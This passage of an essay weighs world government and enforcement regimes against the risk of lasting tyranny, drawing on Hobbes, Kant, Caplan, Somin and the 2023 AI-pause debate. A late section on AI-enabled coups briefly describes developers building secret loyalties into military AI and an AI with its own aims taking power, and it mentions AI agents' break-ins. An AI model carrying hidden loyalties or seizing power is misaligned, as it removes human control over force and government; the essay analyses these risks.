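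Hobbes compared kings, who had no sovereign above them, to gladiators pointing weapons at one another. But he did not say that kings needed a sovereign, as he thought individuals did. He thought hostility between kings made their subjects less miserable than having no government would, because people could still farm and trade behind guarded frontiers. He also thought that leagues between states were lawful, and useful while they lasted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with first stating the argument that a world state is unnecessary.

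Nuclear weapons weaken this reasoning. A small nuclear power can destroy a great power's cities, much as a weak man in Hobbes's state of nature can kill a strong one who is asleep, and a large nuclear war would leave few farmers or merchants alive on either side. In the 1990s the political scientist Daniel Deudney argued that destructive technology had made states as vulnerable as individuals in the state of nature, which gave them the same reason to submit to a common power. An engineered pathogen would make states more vulnerable still, because the attacker might not be a state.

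Relations between countries still differ from Hobbes's state of nature. A sleeping person can't fight back, but a country with nuclear submarines can retaliate even after a surprise attack. Most people in a nuclear-armed world also go to work without fear on an ordinary day. The Hobbesian case for a world sovereign therefore depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad the sovereign would be.

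Hobbes was not much worried about bad sovereigns. His sovereign answers to nobody, and he thought "tyranny" was just what discontented people called monarchy. If tyranny means power that its subjects cannot check or remove, he recommended tyranny as the lesser evil. John Locke later objected that this was like taking care to avoid polecats and foxes while thinking it safe to be eaten by lions.

### Kant's warning

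Immanuel Kant thought states ought in theory to unite in a world republic, but in practice he recommended a voluntary federation. He wrote in 1793 that universal peace under a single head might be more dangerous to freedom than war, since it could lead to "the most fearful despotism", as had happened more than once in states that grew too large. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) he added that laws weaken as a government's reach expands, and that a "soulless despotism" would destroy the seed of good and finally decay into anarchy.

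Kant seems to object that a world state would be both too weak and too strong, and these objections can describe successive stages. A distant government cannot get people to respect its laws, so it relies on force. Force destroys the habits that let people govern themselves, so little is left to hold them together when the force eventually fails.

Scholars disagree about what Kant was warning against. Pauline Kleingeld thinks he objected only to creating a world state by violence, and Arthur Ripstein reads the passage as a rejection of colonialism. If they are right, the warning would not apply to a world state that every country joined freely. Bo Fang disagrees in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024). Kant conceded that most states had begun in violence, and he judged whether a state was despotic by how it governed rather than how it began. He called a government despotic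 if the people who made the laws also carried them out, because they could then treat the public's will as their own.

Fang asks why Kant expected ordinary states to reform themselves gradually but had less hope for a world state. One reason is that a world state's business would be so remote from most people's lives that they would lose interest in debating it. Another is that an ordinary ruler who crushes freedom also damages trade and industry, which leaves the country weaker than its neighbours, while a world ruler would have no neighbours to fear. On Fang's reading, Kant thought a world state would be in greater danger of becoming despotic than other states, whether one person or many ruled it, but not that it was bound to become so.

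The argument from remoteness is weaker now than it was in 1795. India's parliament makes laws for about 1.4 billion people, more than were alive in Kant's day, and hundreds of millions of them vote. Nobody has tested the argument about neighbours, because every state, including India, has neighbours.

The American philosopher John Rawls adopted Kant's warning in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He thought a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire, torn by civil strife as regions tried to win their freedom. But he would have allowed international organisations to respond to grave violations of human rights with sanctions or even military intervention, which is roughly level 4 of the enforcement scale.

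### The movement after 1945

President Truman kept in his wallet some lines by Tennyson about a "Parliament of man" and a "Federation of the world". After Hiroshima, many people thought that such a federation had become urgent. Albert Einstein wrote in 1946 that a world government should settle conflicts between nations by judicial decision and have sole control of offensive weapons. As late as 1950, according to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (Craig, 2008), a US Senate subcommittee was considering motions in favour of world federalism.

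The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted a single world government with a monopoly of military force. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) lists the other conditions he thought a scientific society needed to be stable: enough economic equality to end envy, a low birth rate everywhere, and room for people to use their own initiative. Russell expected world government to come first and make the rest possible. A critic of world government would say that equality and freedom should come first, because people without them have little chance of getting either from a ruler with all the weapons.

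The failure of the Baruch Plan in 1946 showed that neither superpower would trust a world government while the other had bombs or might soon build them. According to Craig, Russell at one point argued that since the powers would not disarm, a world government was needed immediately, and that the only way to get one was to make war on the Soviet Union. A government created by such a war could hardly claim the consent of the people it had conquered.

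The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr objected that people obey a government mainly because they already feel they belong to the same community, and that a government cannot create that feeling by passing a constitution. The world had too little of this feeling in the 1940s. He feared that a world government set up anyway would have to use authoritarian methods to stay in power.

History only partly supports Niebuhr. In 1789 perhaps half the people of France spoke no French, and the French state was largely responsible for later turning them into a nation, through schools and conscription. So governments can create communities. But teachers punished children for speaking Breton or Occitan, the kind of method Niebuhr feared, and a world state would have thousands of languages. Even a shared language and constitution may not hold a country together. Americans had both in 1861, and hundreds of thousands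 of them died in a war over secession.

Around 1960, Niebuhr and another prominent American thinker, Hans Morgenthau, came to believe that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, but they still had no idea how to create one.

### Modern arguments for a world state

Craig argues that nuclear deterrence cannot last for ever. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Cuba in 1962, even though neither country's basic security was at stake. A warning system may fail or a leader may panic in some future crisis, so war remains possible as long as separate states have nuclear arsenals. Looser cooperation would not solve this, he argues, because a great power that wanted to fight could ignore it. The European Union could not stop Britain, then a member, from joining the invasion of Iraq.

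He makes two replies to Kant. The first is that Kant was comparing a world state with eighteenth-century wars, which could not have killed everyone. The second, which he takes from Deudney, is that governments often justify heavy taxes, conscription and censorship by pointing to foreign enemies, which a world government would not have.

This is almost the reverse of Fang's argument, although both start from the absence of rivals. Both could be partly right, since foreign enemies give rulers a reason to keep their people productive and an excuse for repression. But a world authority created to stop people from releasing pathogens would have a permanent enemy at home. It could truthfully say that anyone might be planning a release, which is a better excuse for watching everybody than most foreign enemies provide.

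The political scientist Alexander Wendt thinks that a world state is inevitable. In a 2003 article, he argued that individuals and groups struggle for recognition: they want others to accept them as equals with a right to exist. States cannot reliably give each other this recognition while they can attack whenever they like. Powerful states can ignore the demands of weak ones for a time, but this becomes harder as destructive weapons spread to smaller countries and to groups such as al-Qaeda. Wendt expects states to stop settling disputes by force, then to defend any state that is attacked, and finally to accept a common authority over the use of force. That authority would not need a single leader or a single army, and countries could keep their own cultures and local politics.

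Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable is too strong, because the nuclear war it is supposed to prevent might come first. But his theory contains a reply to Kant's fear that a world state would become a tyranny. If people go on struggling until others recognise them, a world tyranny would be unstable, because its subjects would never accept it. This reply works only if the rulers cannot change what people want.

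There is also a democratic argument for world government. A war between the United States and Russia could kill a Swiss voter who has no say over either country's nuclear weapons. Fishermen on a low-lying island cannot vote against the governments whose emissions are flooding it. The political theorist James Bohman describes separate democracies as "a thousand tiny fortresses" whose citizens dominate everybody outside. In *Global Democracy* (2008), the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö proposes a world government that answers to a parliament elected by the whole world. Luis Cabrera has argued for a democratic world state to protect individual rights.

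This is a good argument for giving people a say in decisions that could kill them, but giving everyone a say in everything would leave some people with much less control over their own affairs. Danes now choose their whole government. In a world election they would have fewer than one vote in a thousand, while India and China together would have more than a third. Everybody would gain some influence over distant dangers and lose some over local matters, so a world parliament would be easier to justify if it dealt only with a few global dangers.

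### How totalitarian regimes have ended

*Totalitarian* regimes are tyrannies that also try to control private life, association and belief. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan cites estimates that the Soviet government killed about 20 million civilians, the Nazis 25 million and Mao's China 65 million. None of the three regimes stayed totalitarian for even a century. Caplan asks whether their short duration was "inherent or accidental", as he put it on Econlib (2005).

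Caplan thinks the Nazi, Soviet and Maoist regimes ended or changed largely by accident. Hitler faced no serious opposition inside Germany once he was dictator, and he fell only because he lost a war that his generals had been less eager to fight. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Their governments were very secure while millions of people were starving, and reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan therefore rejects the common view that these regimes changed because they could no longer afford their policies.

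They changed because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives. Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, released most of the slave labourers. The Soviet leadership later struggled to find reliable veterans of the Stalin years and in 1985 appointed Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms got out of control. In China, Deng Xiaoping returned farming to private hands in practice after Mao's death. Caplan thinks such people lost faith mainly because they could see richer and happier countries abroad.

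A regime could keep its future leaders ignorant of the outside world by isolating the country, as North Korea has done. But an isolated country cannot borrow foreign ideas, so it falls behind and may eventually become too weak to defend itself. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma. A totalitarian world state would not face it, because its officials would have no better-run country to envy, and the state could stagnate without a stronger country threatening it.

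New technology could help such a regime by making successors more reliable. Caplan thinks better surveillance would help less than people expect, because regimes have jailed ordinary dissidents fairly easily without it and the dangerous sceptics are inside the ruling party. Brain scans or genetic tests might find those sceptics, and drugs might make people docile. If medicine could stop ageing, the first dictator might never need a successor.

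Caplan also estimates the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000:

| Assumption | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality is cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening exists under extensive government regulation | 10% |
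| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| Only one country remains | 25% |

Caplan admits that these numbers are guesses, but he gives them because "serious risk" can mean almost anything, while a number can be compared with other numbers and changed when new evidence arrives. By his figures, a world with one country is 250 times as likely to end in lasting totalitarianism as a world that keeps all its countries. They also imply that he thought the chance of a single world country was at most about 20 per cent, since a higher chance would push his overall estimate above 5 per cent. Someone who agrees with Wendt that a world state is certain, but otherwise trusts Caplan, should raise that estimate to 25 per cent.

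When the book came out, Caplan wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger, and that readers who feared for their own future after reading his chapter were taking him too seriously. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, the risk would still matter a lot, because a thousand years of totalitarian rule would affect an enormous number of people.

Caplan's historical evidence is thin. He points out that the Soviet bloc's collapse was so interconnected that it counts as only one case. Regimes can also collapse without foreign comparisons. In 221 BC the state of Qin conquered its last rival and ruled most of the world its subjects knew, under harsh laws. The first emperor died in 210 BC, rebellions broke out the next year, and the dynasty had fallen by 206 BC. Qin had nothing like brain scans, but its fall suggests that a cruel government can collapse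 over succession even when it has no serious rival. North Korea suggests that Caplan may also be too optimistic about a divided world, since one family has passed power from father to son twice, next door to a much richer and freer country.

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls establishing lasting totalitarian rule a "tall order". A regime would have to dominate much of the world, then remove its foreign rivals, suppress resistance and prevent social change. This is a good reason to doubt that a regime starting from one country would succeed, but a weaker one if a world authority already exists, because whoever captured it would already dominate much of the world and have no foreign rivals to remove. Bostrom's worry about a single point of failure is much the same.

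Caplan's chapter reports Bostrom's reply that a democratic world government might be better than the present system at preventing a totalitarian one. For example, it could stop a country that had made a breakthrough in AI from conquering the rest. Caplan doubted that any country could keep such a breakthrough to itself long enough to conquer the others. Scher and colleagues estimate that China is about six months behind the United States in AI, which gives his doubt some support unless the leading country could win within six months.

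### Nowhere to flee

Caplan is mainly concerned with a tyranny's officials, while Ilya Somin, an American law professor, is mainly concerned with the people who want to escape it. In *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, Somin (2017) notes that most opponents of world government are nationalists. He dislikes nationalism and favours nearly open borders, but he also opposes a world state, partly because nobody could emigrate from it.

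In a later version of the article for the Cato Institute, he argues that moving is often a better way to choose a government than voting. One vote almost never changes an election, so most people have little reason to study politics. A family deciding where to live will get the government it picks, so it has good reason to learn about it first. Governments also compete for workers and businesses, and they can learn from each other's successes. A world government would have no competitors, and its voters would have even more to keep track of than they do now.

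The obvious reply is that many of the people who most need exit already lack it. North Koreans cannot leave, and no rich country will admit many of the refugees who escape. A world government might open the borders that now keep them out. Somin concedes this but points out that many governments maintain or tolerate barriers to movement inside their own countries. He thinks states could also open their borders without a world government, although few seem eager to.

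He also considers how long a democratic world government would stay democratic. If it had a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of becoming one within a century. (Somin's article says 37 per cent, which is the chance of avoiding dictatorship.) He thinks the yearly risk could be higher, since most of the world's people have lived in a democracy only briefly or never. Even so, he guesses that if a world government were set up, the chance of global totalitarianism in the next century or two would be far below 50 per cent.

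Democracies recover as well as fall, which that calculation leaves out. Suppose the yearly chance of falling into dictatorship stays at 1 per cent. The share of time that the world spends under dictatorship in the long run then depends on how easily people can end one:

| Chance each year that a dictatorship ends | Long-run share of time under dictatorship |
|---|---|
| 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
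| 0% | 100% |

Caplan's and Somin's arguments matter most for the left-hand column. A dictatorship would be harder to end without foreign armies, foreign examples or somewhere to organise in exile. If people could never end one, even a very small yearly risk of falling into dictatorship would eventually leave them in one permanently. A divided world is partly protected against this because its countries rarely all become tyrannies at once, though dictatorship can spread in waves, as it did in the 1930s.

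Supporters of world government usually answer that it could be a federation, with most power left to countries or regions. Somin is doubtful, because the central governments of the United States, Canada and Australia have all grown much stronger over time, especially in crises. But none of the three is a tyranny, so his examples show that federal limits can weaken without freedom being lost. All three did, however, have other free countries to compare themselves with, which a world government would not have.

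### Tyranny without a world state

Hitler, Stalin and Mao all came to power in a world of independent states, and war between those states helped them. Lenin took over a country that was losing the First World War, Hitler exploited resentment about how that war had ended, and Mao's communists gained strength while Japan was fighting their rivals. Other states eventually destroyed the Nazi regime, but only in a war that killed more than 50 million people. A comparison of a world state with the present system should include these deaths too.

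National independence can also protect a tyrant. Governments regularly tell foreigners to stay out of their internal affairs, and a dictator with a powerful ally can expect a veto in the Security Council, as Assad got from Russia. A world authority that could remove such rulers would help many people, but it could also remove a good government, and no outside government would be left to object.

So a world of separate states has more tyrannies, while a world state risks a single, much bigger one. Most of the reasons to expect such a tyranny to last apply only at level 6 of the enforcement scale. A level 5 inspectorate depends on its members, which remain separate countries with their own armies, newspapers and borders that people can cross.

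Caplan worries that such a body would not stay at level 5. He imagines countries tiring of separate environmental treaties and signing one that covers everything. They then pressure countries that refuse to join and set up a global agency to enforce the rules. Because environmental rules affect most of the economy, the agency ends up taking over much of what national governments now do, and a political union follows. He cites the European Union as evidence that governments can give up a surprising amount of independence without being conquered.

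But the European Union shows how slow and incomplete the process can be. It began as a coal and steel community in the 1950s and still has no army. Britain left in 2020, and nobody tried to stop it by force. A body that inspects laboratories could gradually become a world government, but its members would have many chances to notice the change and refuse it.

### Thiel on the fear of catastrophe

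The writer Robert Wright remarked that an alien invasion would make world government respectable overnight, and that terrorism, epidemics and environmental damage might do so more slowly. In 2000 he asked whether people would rather live without fear of a biological attack or without fear that international inspectors might search their freezers for anthrax. He thought the answer was obvious. Caplan calls this best-case thinking, because the inspectors might search more than freezers.

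The investor Peter Thiel agrees that fear could have this effect and thinks it is the most likely route to a world tyranny. He has argued this in Christian terms in lectures, interviews and essays, including one written with Sam Wolfe in 2026. In Christian tradition the Antichrist is a false saviour who gains power before the end of the world, and Saint Paul warns that destruction will come suddenly while people talk of peace and safety. Thiel told the *New York Times* in 2025 that an Antichrist could take over today by talking constantly about Armageddon and existential risk. In his view, frightened people would accept a global authority with the power to stop dangerous technology, and would then be unable to remove it.

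Thiel has used Bostrom as evidence, quoting his list of four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, ensuring that no large population has "a wide and recognizably human distribution of motives", establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance. Thiel quotes the list accurately but leaves out Bostrom's condition that the vulnerable world hypothesis has to be true, so the list sounds like a programme Bostrom is recommending.

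Critics also point to Palantir, which Thiel co-founded and which sells data-analysis software to armies, police forces and intelligence agencies. Ross Douthat, who interviewed him for the *Times*, suggested that an Antichrist who wanted to halt progress might be very happy to keep what Palantir had already built. According to press reports of Thiel's 2025 lectures, he named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, as the kind of person he had in mind. Neither of them controls a police force. Governments and companies with power over surveillance and AI seem closer to being able to establish a tyranny, and they could do it without making anyone afraid of the end of the world.

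Fear of catastrophe has also failed to produce a world government. In the late 1940s, people were terrified of nuclear war, and some of the most famous scientists of the time told them that only a world state could prevent it. No world state was formed, and the Cold War followed. The AI companies' warnings in 2026 led to nothing stronger than a voluntary accord.

Caplan makes much the same argument as Thiel without the theology. He thinks the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement believes that the world faces a grave danger that only great sacrifices can prevent. Communists believed this about private property and the Nazis about race. Many problems once called intolerable turned out to be less harmful than the cure, so he warns that "unification itself is the greater threat". But he accepts that if humanity were doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism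 would be the lesser evil.

After that concession, much depends on whether the danger is real, which neither Caplan's history nor Thiel's theology can settle. A warning can be true even if a would-be tyrant finds it useful, and people who would lose money from regulation can likewise exploit the fear of tyranny. Thiel's argument still gives a reason to be careful about who judges the evidence, especially when the public cannot see it. A government that says a new pathogen could kill billions may have good reason to keep the details secret, but people would then have to obey without being able to check the claim, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

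It is also unclear when a world authority's emergency powers would end. A government that takes extra powers in a war loses its excuse for them when the war ends, but an authority set up to stop engineered pathogens could always truthfully say that somebody still knew how to make one.

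## How should the risk of catastrophe be weighed against the risk of lasting tyranny?

Bryan Caplan fears world government more than most of the dangers it might prevent, but he accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism would be better than certain doom. Real choices are rarely that clear. An enforcement regime, such as a treaty with inspectors or a world authority, might remove part of an uncertain danger while adding an uncertain risk of a tyranny that nobody could end. Whether that is a good exchange depends on five quantities:

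- *c* is the chance of catastrophe without the regime.
- *e* is the share of that chance the regime would remove.
- *t*₀ is the chance of lasting tyranny without the regime.
- *t*₁ is the chance of lasting tyranny with it.
- *L* is how bad lasting tyranny would be compared with the catastrophe, so 1 means equally bad and 0.1 means a tenth as bad.

On this measure alone, the regime is worth having if

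*e* × *c* > (*t*₁ − *t*₀) × *L*

Suppose a regime would halve a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe but raise the chance of lasting tyranny from 2 to 5 per cent, and suppose tyranny would be half as bad as the catastrophe. The regime would then remove 5 percentage points of catastrophe risk and add 3 points of tyranny risk, which are as bad as 1.5 points of catastrophe risk, so it would be worth having.

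*L* depends on the catastrophe and the tyranny being compared. A tyranny that people escaped after a thousand years might have an *L* well below 1 when compared with extinction. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of humanity, and the survivors might rebuild within a century or two. A permanent tyranny could have an *L* far above 1 when compared with such a disaster. The same regime could therefore be justified if it prevented extinction but not if it prevented only a milder catastrophe.

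The rule leaves out ordinary costs, such as lost inventions and years of intrusive inspection that eventually end.

### Two cases with opposite answers

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (September 2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose opposed a worldwide pause on AI development, even if governments agreed to one, because she thought the global government needed to enforce it would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. She also thought governments were very unlikely to agree.

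In the comments below the essay, Belrose put that risk at 30 to 40 per cent if a global pause worked, and the risk of existential catastrophe from AI that fails to do what its makers intend at only 1 to 2 per cent. If we take the middle of each range and assume, in the regime's favour, that it would remove the risk of catastrophe entirely, we can work out how bad lasting tyranny could be, relative to the catastrophe, before the regime did more harm than good. If there would be no risk of lasting tyranny without the regime, it is worth having only if this ratio, *L*, is below 1.5 divided by 35, or about 4 per cent.

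Now suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, which is within the range Amodei has given for AI. A regime that cut that chance to 10 per cent but added 5 percentage points of tyranny risk would be worth having even if tyranny were as bad as the catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe | Share removed | Added risk of tyranny | Worth having if *L* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (Belrose) | All | 35 points (Belrose) | 0.04 |
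| 1.5% (Belrose) | All | 5 points | 0.3 |
| 20% | Half | 35 points (Belrose) | 0.29 |
| 20% | Half | 5 points | 2 |

Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad would accept only the regime in the last row. Anyone who agrees with Belrose about either risk has enough reason to reject the other regimes.

Her estimate of catastrophe covers only one kind of failure. A pause might also prevent people from misusing AI, and counting misuse would make *c* larger. But she also argues that a badly designed pause could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. If governments stopped the training of new models but let chips keep improving at their past rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing after ten years. AI might then improve very suddenly when the pause ended, leaving researchers little time to correct mistakes. In that case, *e* in the rule would be small or even negative.

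David Manheim, who also wrote about the fragile world hypothesis, objected that Belrose had not said whether she meant a pause enforced by a new world body with military powers or one based on an ordinary treaty with inspections. He pointed out that treaties had mostly contained nuclear weapons without producing a world dictatorship. Belrose replied that an ordinary treaty might be enough, but that a pause would very likely need global governance. They disagreed mainly about how much enforcement a pause would need. The history of nuclear treaties supports Manheim's view, provided that dangerous AI remains about as hard to make as a nuclear bomb.

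### Why a long pause might need a police state

Dangerous AI may become easier to make. In the same debate, Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that governments would impose restrictions that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years and had no fixed end. A short pause could easily become a long one. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power stations, intending to do so for three months. They never reopened, and Germany closed its last nuclear stations in 2023. Governments might also promise to end an AI pause once developers proved their systems safe, which Barnett doubts anyone could do for decades.

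Over that time, training would become much cheaper. Barnett estimated that 10²⁴ calculations, which might eventually be enough to train an AI as capable as a person, already cost about $1 million. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945. If a ban on chip factories made chips eleven times as expensive, about a decade more progress would cancel the increase. Barnett also thought stopping the search for more efficient methods, as MIRI later proposed, would require policing what people wrote.

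Barnett compares this with tax havens. Governments have tried for years to stop them, but a small country can still get rich by setting a low tax rate, and a country that developed advanced AI alone might get far richer. He concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, though he says he is uncertain. He would consider a police state the lesser evil if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the evidence fell well short of showing this, partly because GPT-4 behaved so well. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 weaken the argument from GPT-4's behavior, although they were far from catastrophic.

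One commenter called global totalitarianism "extremely unlikely" and said that people and states would almost certainly abandon the pause before it came to that. If so, *e* would fall, *t*₁ would hardly rise, and the main danger would be a failed pause. Barnett answered that about 26 per cent of people already lived in closed autocracies. That shows that national dictatorship is common, but the commenter doubted that anyone could impose one on the whole world.

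Another warning comes from thedavidsj, the online name of a specialist who has advised the American government on export controls for AI chips. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* argues that uranium controls are a poor model for controlling AI chips. Inspectors can control a nuclear power station's fuel without watching anybody who uses the electricity. But a chip does its users' work, so controlling what it does means looking into the work of everyone who uses it. The specialist spent months looking for a way to identify only the dangerous uses while keeping the rest private, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

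Because the electricity meters that Kimpson and colleagues tested measure only electricity use, they would intrude much less but could not tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. The essay accepts some export controls and some checks on who buys chips, but argues that heavier controls would probably be more dangerous than the disasters they would prevent, especially while democracy is weakening in many countries. It adds that a permanent authoritarian society might be "worse than no future at all". On that view, *L* is above 1, and even the regime in the last row of the table could fail the test.

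### Tyranny without an enforcer

The calculation with Belrose's figures assumed that nobody would establish a lasting tyranny without a global pause. But Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) how AI could help someone do so even if there were no pause.

Someone who wants to seize a country normally needs thousands of soldiers and officials to obey, and they can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. AI could make such refusals irrelevant in three ways. A president or general might replace soldiers and officials with machines that obeyed only him. A developer might build a secret loyalty into systems that an army later bought. Or a small group might have sole access to AI much better at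 strategy, hacking and weapons design than anyone else's.

So *t*₀ is above zero, and perhaps well above it. The rule depends on the difference between *t*₁ and *t*₀. If a regime made such coups less likely, it might lower the total risk of lasting tyranny despite adding some risk of its own. If it reduced that risk from 10 per cent to 7, for instance, it would be worth having even if it prevented no catastrophes, and the worse tyranny would be, the stronger the case for the regime.

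*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, makes this claim for Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, the United States and China would register and inspect chip factories, data centres and large buyers, and eventually each could halt the chips remotely. Companies would have to publish their research methods and keep their AI capabilities within a slowly rising limit. The AI Futures Project expects that under the plan, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power in 2035. Alexander expects that without the plan, one company, or the government that controlled it, would gain an enormous lead over everyone else.

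He compares the chip rules with those for Xanax, a sedative that American factories and pharmacies can handle only if they register and accept inspections. Patients and doctors find these rules annoying, but nobody thinks they have made the country a police state. He thinks Plan A would restrict freedom mainly through stricter regulation of the chip industry, perhaps a temporary tax on phones and laptops, and a ban on training new *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run.

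The comparison works as long as a few large factories make the chips. Alexander also mentions cocaine, whose prohibition led to police raids without warning and to drug cartels. Enforcing AI rules could come to resemble that if small groups could train dangerous models on common hardware. Xanax also wouldn't help a government dominate its rivals, whereas whoever controlled the world's AI chips would control a main source of economic and military power. Alexander admits that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power, such as the ban on open-weight models, and drop the parts that spread it.

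The two risks also affect each other. One comment on the coup paper points out that a person attempting a coup with AI would have to trust the AI to take power and could not easily use other people to control it. If the AI had aims of its own, it could take power for itself. Preventing coups would therefore also prevent some catastrophes, while putting one leader in charge of all the most advanced AI might increase both risks.

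### Estimates without evidence

None of the five quantities comes from measurement. There has never been an AI catastrophe or a world authority, so *c*, *t*₁ and *e* can't be calculated from past cases. For AI, Belrose put *c* as low as 1 per cent and Amodei put it as high as 25 per cent, while thedavidsj notes that some people claim to be almost certain of catastrophe. Caplan gave numbers for world totalitarianism but called them guesses. *L* is partly a moral judgement, so no experiment could settle it. The people in the 2023 debate all thought AI was dangerous, but according to *Pause For Thought*, another Astral Codex Ten post, they disagreed about what a pause was, whether it was possible and whether it would help.

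Suppose a regime would halve the danger, *c* is anywhere from 1 to 90 per cent, and the added risk of tyranny is 1 to 35 percentage points. The highest *L* at which the regime is worth having then ranges from about 0.01 to 45, so people can reach almost any conclusion they like by choosing their numbers.

The rule is more useful for comparing designs than for deciding whether to have a regime at all. Cutting the added risk of tyranny from 5 points to 1 strengthens the case for a regime as much as learning that the catastrophe was five times as likely. People who will never agree on *c* could still agree that courts, time limits or rival inspectors would improve a treaty, as long as these safeguards didn't make it much less effective.

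Some controls can also wait. Alexander expects governments to adopt strong controls only when the danger is much clearer, and he recommends taking easy, reversible steps until then. This is sensible if the warning comes early enough, but Bostrom worried that it might come only days before the first attack.

### Rights and consent

Some people object to comparing the risks at all, because adding up chances of disaster treats a person's freedom as something others may trade away if enough of them benefit. The people who would live under the regime may never have agreed to it, and someone wrongly imprisoned by inspectors gains little from knowing that the average risk has fallen.

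Few philosophers think such rights hold whatever the consequences. Even Robert Nozick, who thought rights strictly limit what anyone may do to others, left open whether people may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". Appeals to consent can also support enforcement, because a laboratory that might release a pathogen imposes a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it and who also have a claim to protection. Rights are a better argument against particular methods, such as imprisoning a hundred innocent people to catch one plotter, than against all enforcement.

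### Rule by ecological experts

In the 1970s, several writers thought that environmental danger would justify, or at least require, much less freedom. The American economist Robert Heilbroner feared population growth, pollution and nuclear blackmail by desperate poor countries. In *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974), he concluded that governments able to command obedience would probably cope better than democracies. He disliked this conclusion but saw no way to avoid it.

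The political scientist William Ophuls went further in *Ecology and the Politics of Scarcity* (1977). He thought liberal democracy had depended on abundance, which let people pursue their own interests without ruining one another. As resources ran short, he argued, power would have to pass to people with the ecological knowledge to use it wisely. He compared society to a ship on a dangerous voyage, which needs a skilled crew in command.

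But a captain can be a skilled sailor without knowing where the passengers want to go, and Ophuls's passengers would have no way to replace a captain who steered badly. The governments with the most power over their people did not take the best care of the environment, either. Soviet planners diverted so much river water to cotton fields that most of the Aral Sea, once the world's fourth-largest lake, dried up.

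The fear about population turned out to be greatly exaggerated. Women had more than four children each on average in 1974 and have about 2.2 now, and most of that decline happened without compulsion. India tried compulsion during the state of emergency Indira Gandhi declared in 1975. Officials sterilised about 8 million people in a year, many under pressure or by force, and voters removed her government in 1977. An estimate of *c* made in 1974 and based on the experts' fears about population would have justified a great deal of harm.

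Ross Mittiga revived part of the argument in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (2022). Philosophers usually call a government legitimate if it is democratic or respects basic rights. Mittiga argues that it must first be able to keep its people safe. These requirements rarely conflict in normal times, but when they do in an emergency, he thinks safety comes first. He points to the COVID-19 pandemic, when many democracies restricted movement and meetings, and most people considered the restrictions legitimate. He argues that since climate change is an even graver threat, legitimacy may require a similarly authoritarian approach to it. He calls this a reason to act early, so that a crisis never makes such an approach necessary.

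Mittiga's argument seems strongest for a short emergency with a known remedy. People accepted lockdowns partly because they expected them to be temporary, but climate policy will take decades. Safety also includes safety from the government. A ruler nobody can remove might protect people from floods and then put them in camps, which would be a failure by Mittiga's own standard.

The argument also depends on authoritarian power being effective, which Dan Shahar disputes in *Rejecting Eco-Authoritarianism, Again* (2015). Modern admirers of such rule usually have China in mind rather than the Soviet Union. Shahar argues that their model is not an attractive alternative to liberal democracy, even for someone very pessimistic about how democracies will handle ecological crises.

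### Whether autocracies prevent more disasters

Matthew Kahn's *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005) compares deaths from natural disasters in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones, but a typical rich country lost 1.8 people per million a year and a typical poor one lost 9.4. Democracies also lost fewer people than autocracies. Democracy may not be the reason, since the two differ in many other ways, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that dictators protect people better.

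Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt studied emergency powers in *Emergencies* (2022). About nine in ten national constitutions provide for them. After allowing for how severe each natural disaster was, they found to their surprise that more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power.

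Democracy does not guarantee good policy either. Marina Povitkina's *The limits of democracy in tackling climate change* (2018), which used data on 144 countries from 1970 to 2011, found that more democratic countries emitted less carbon dioxide than more autocratic ones only where corruption was low.

The pandemic is harder to interpret because autocracies often published unreliable figures. China kept deaths very low for almost three years with severe controls, but it lifted the controls suddenly in December 2022, and probably more than a million people died within weeks. New Zealand also closed its borders and confined people to their homes, but it held an election in 2020 and reopened after vaccinating most of its population. So a government can impose harsh measures for a time without becoming an autocracy.

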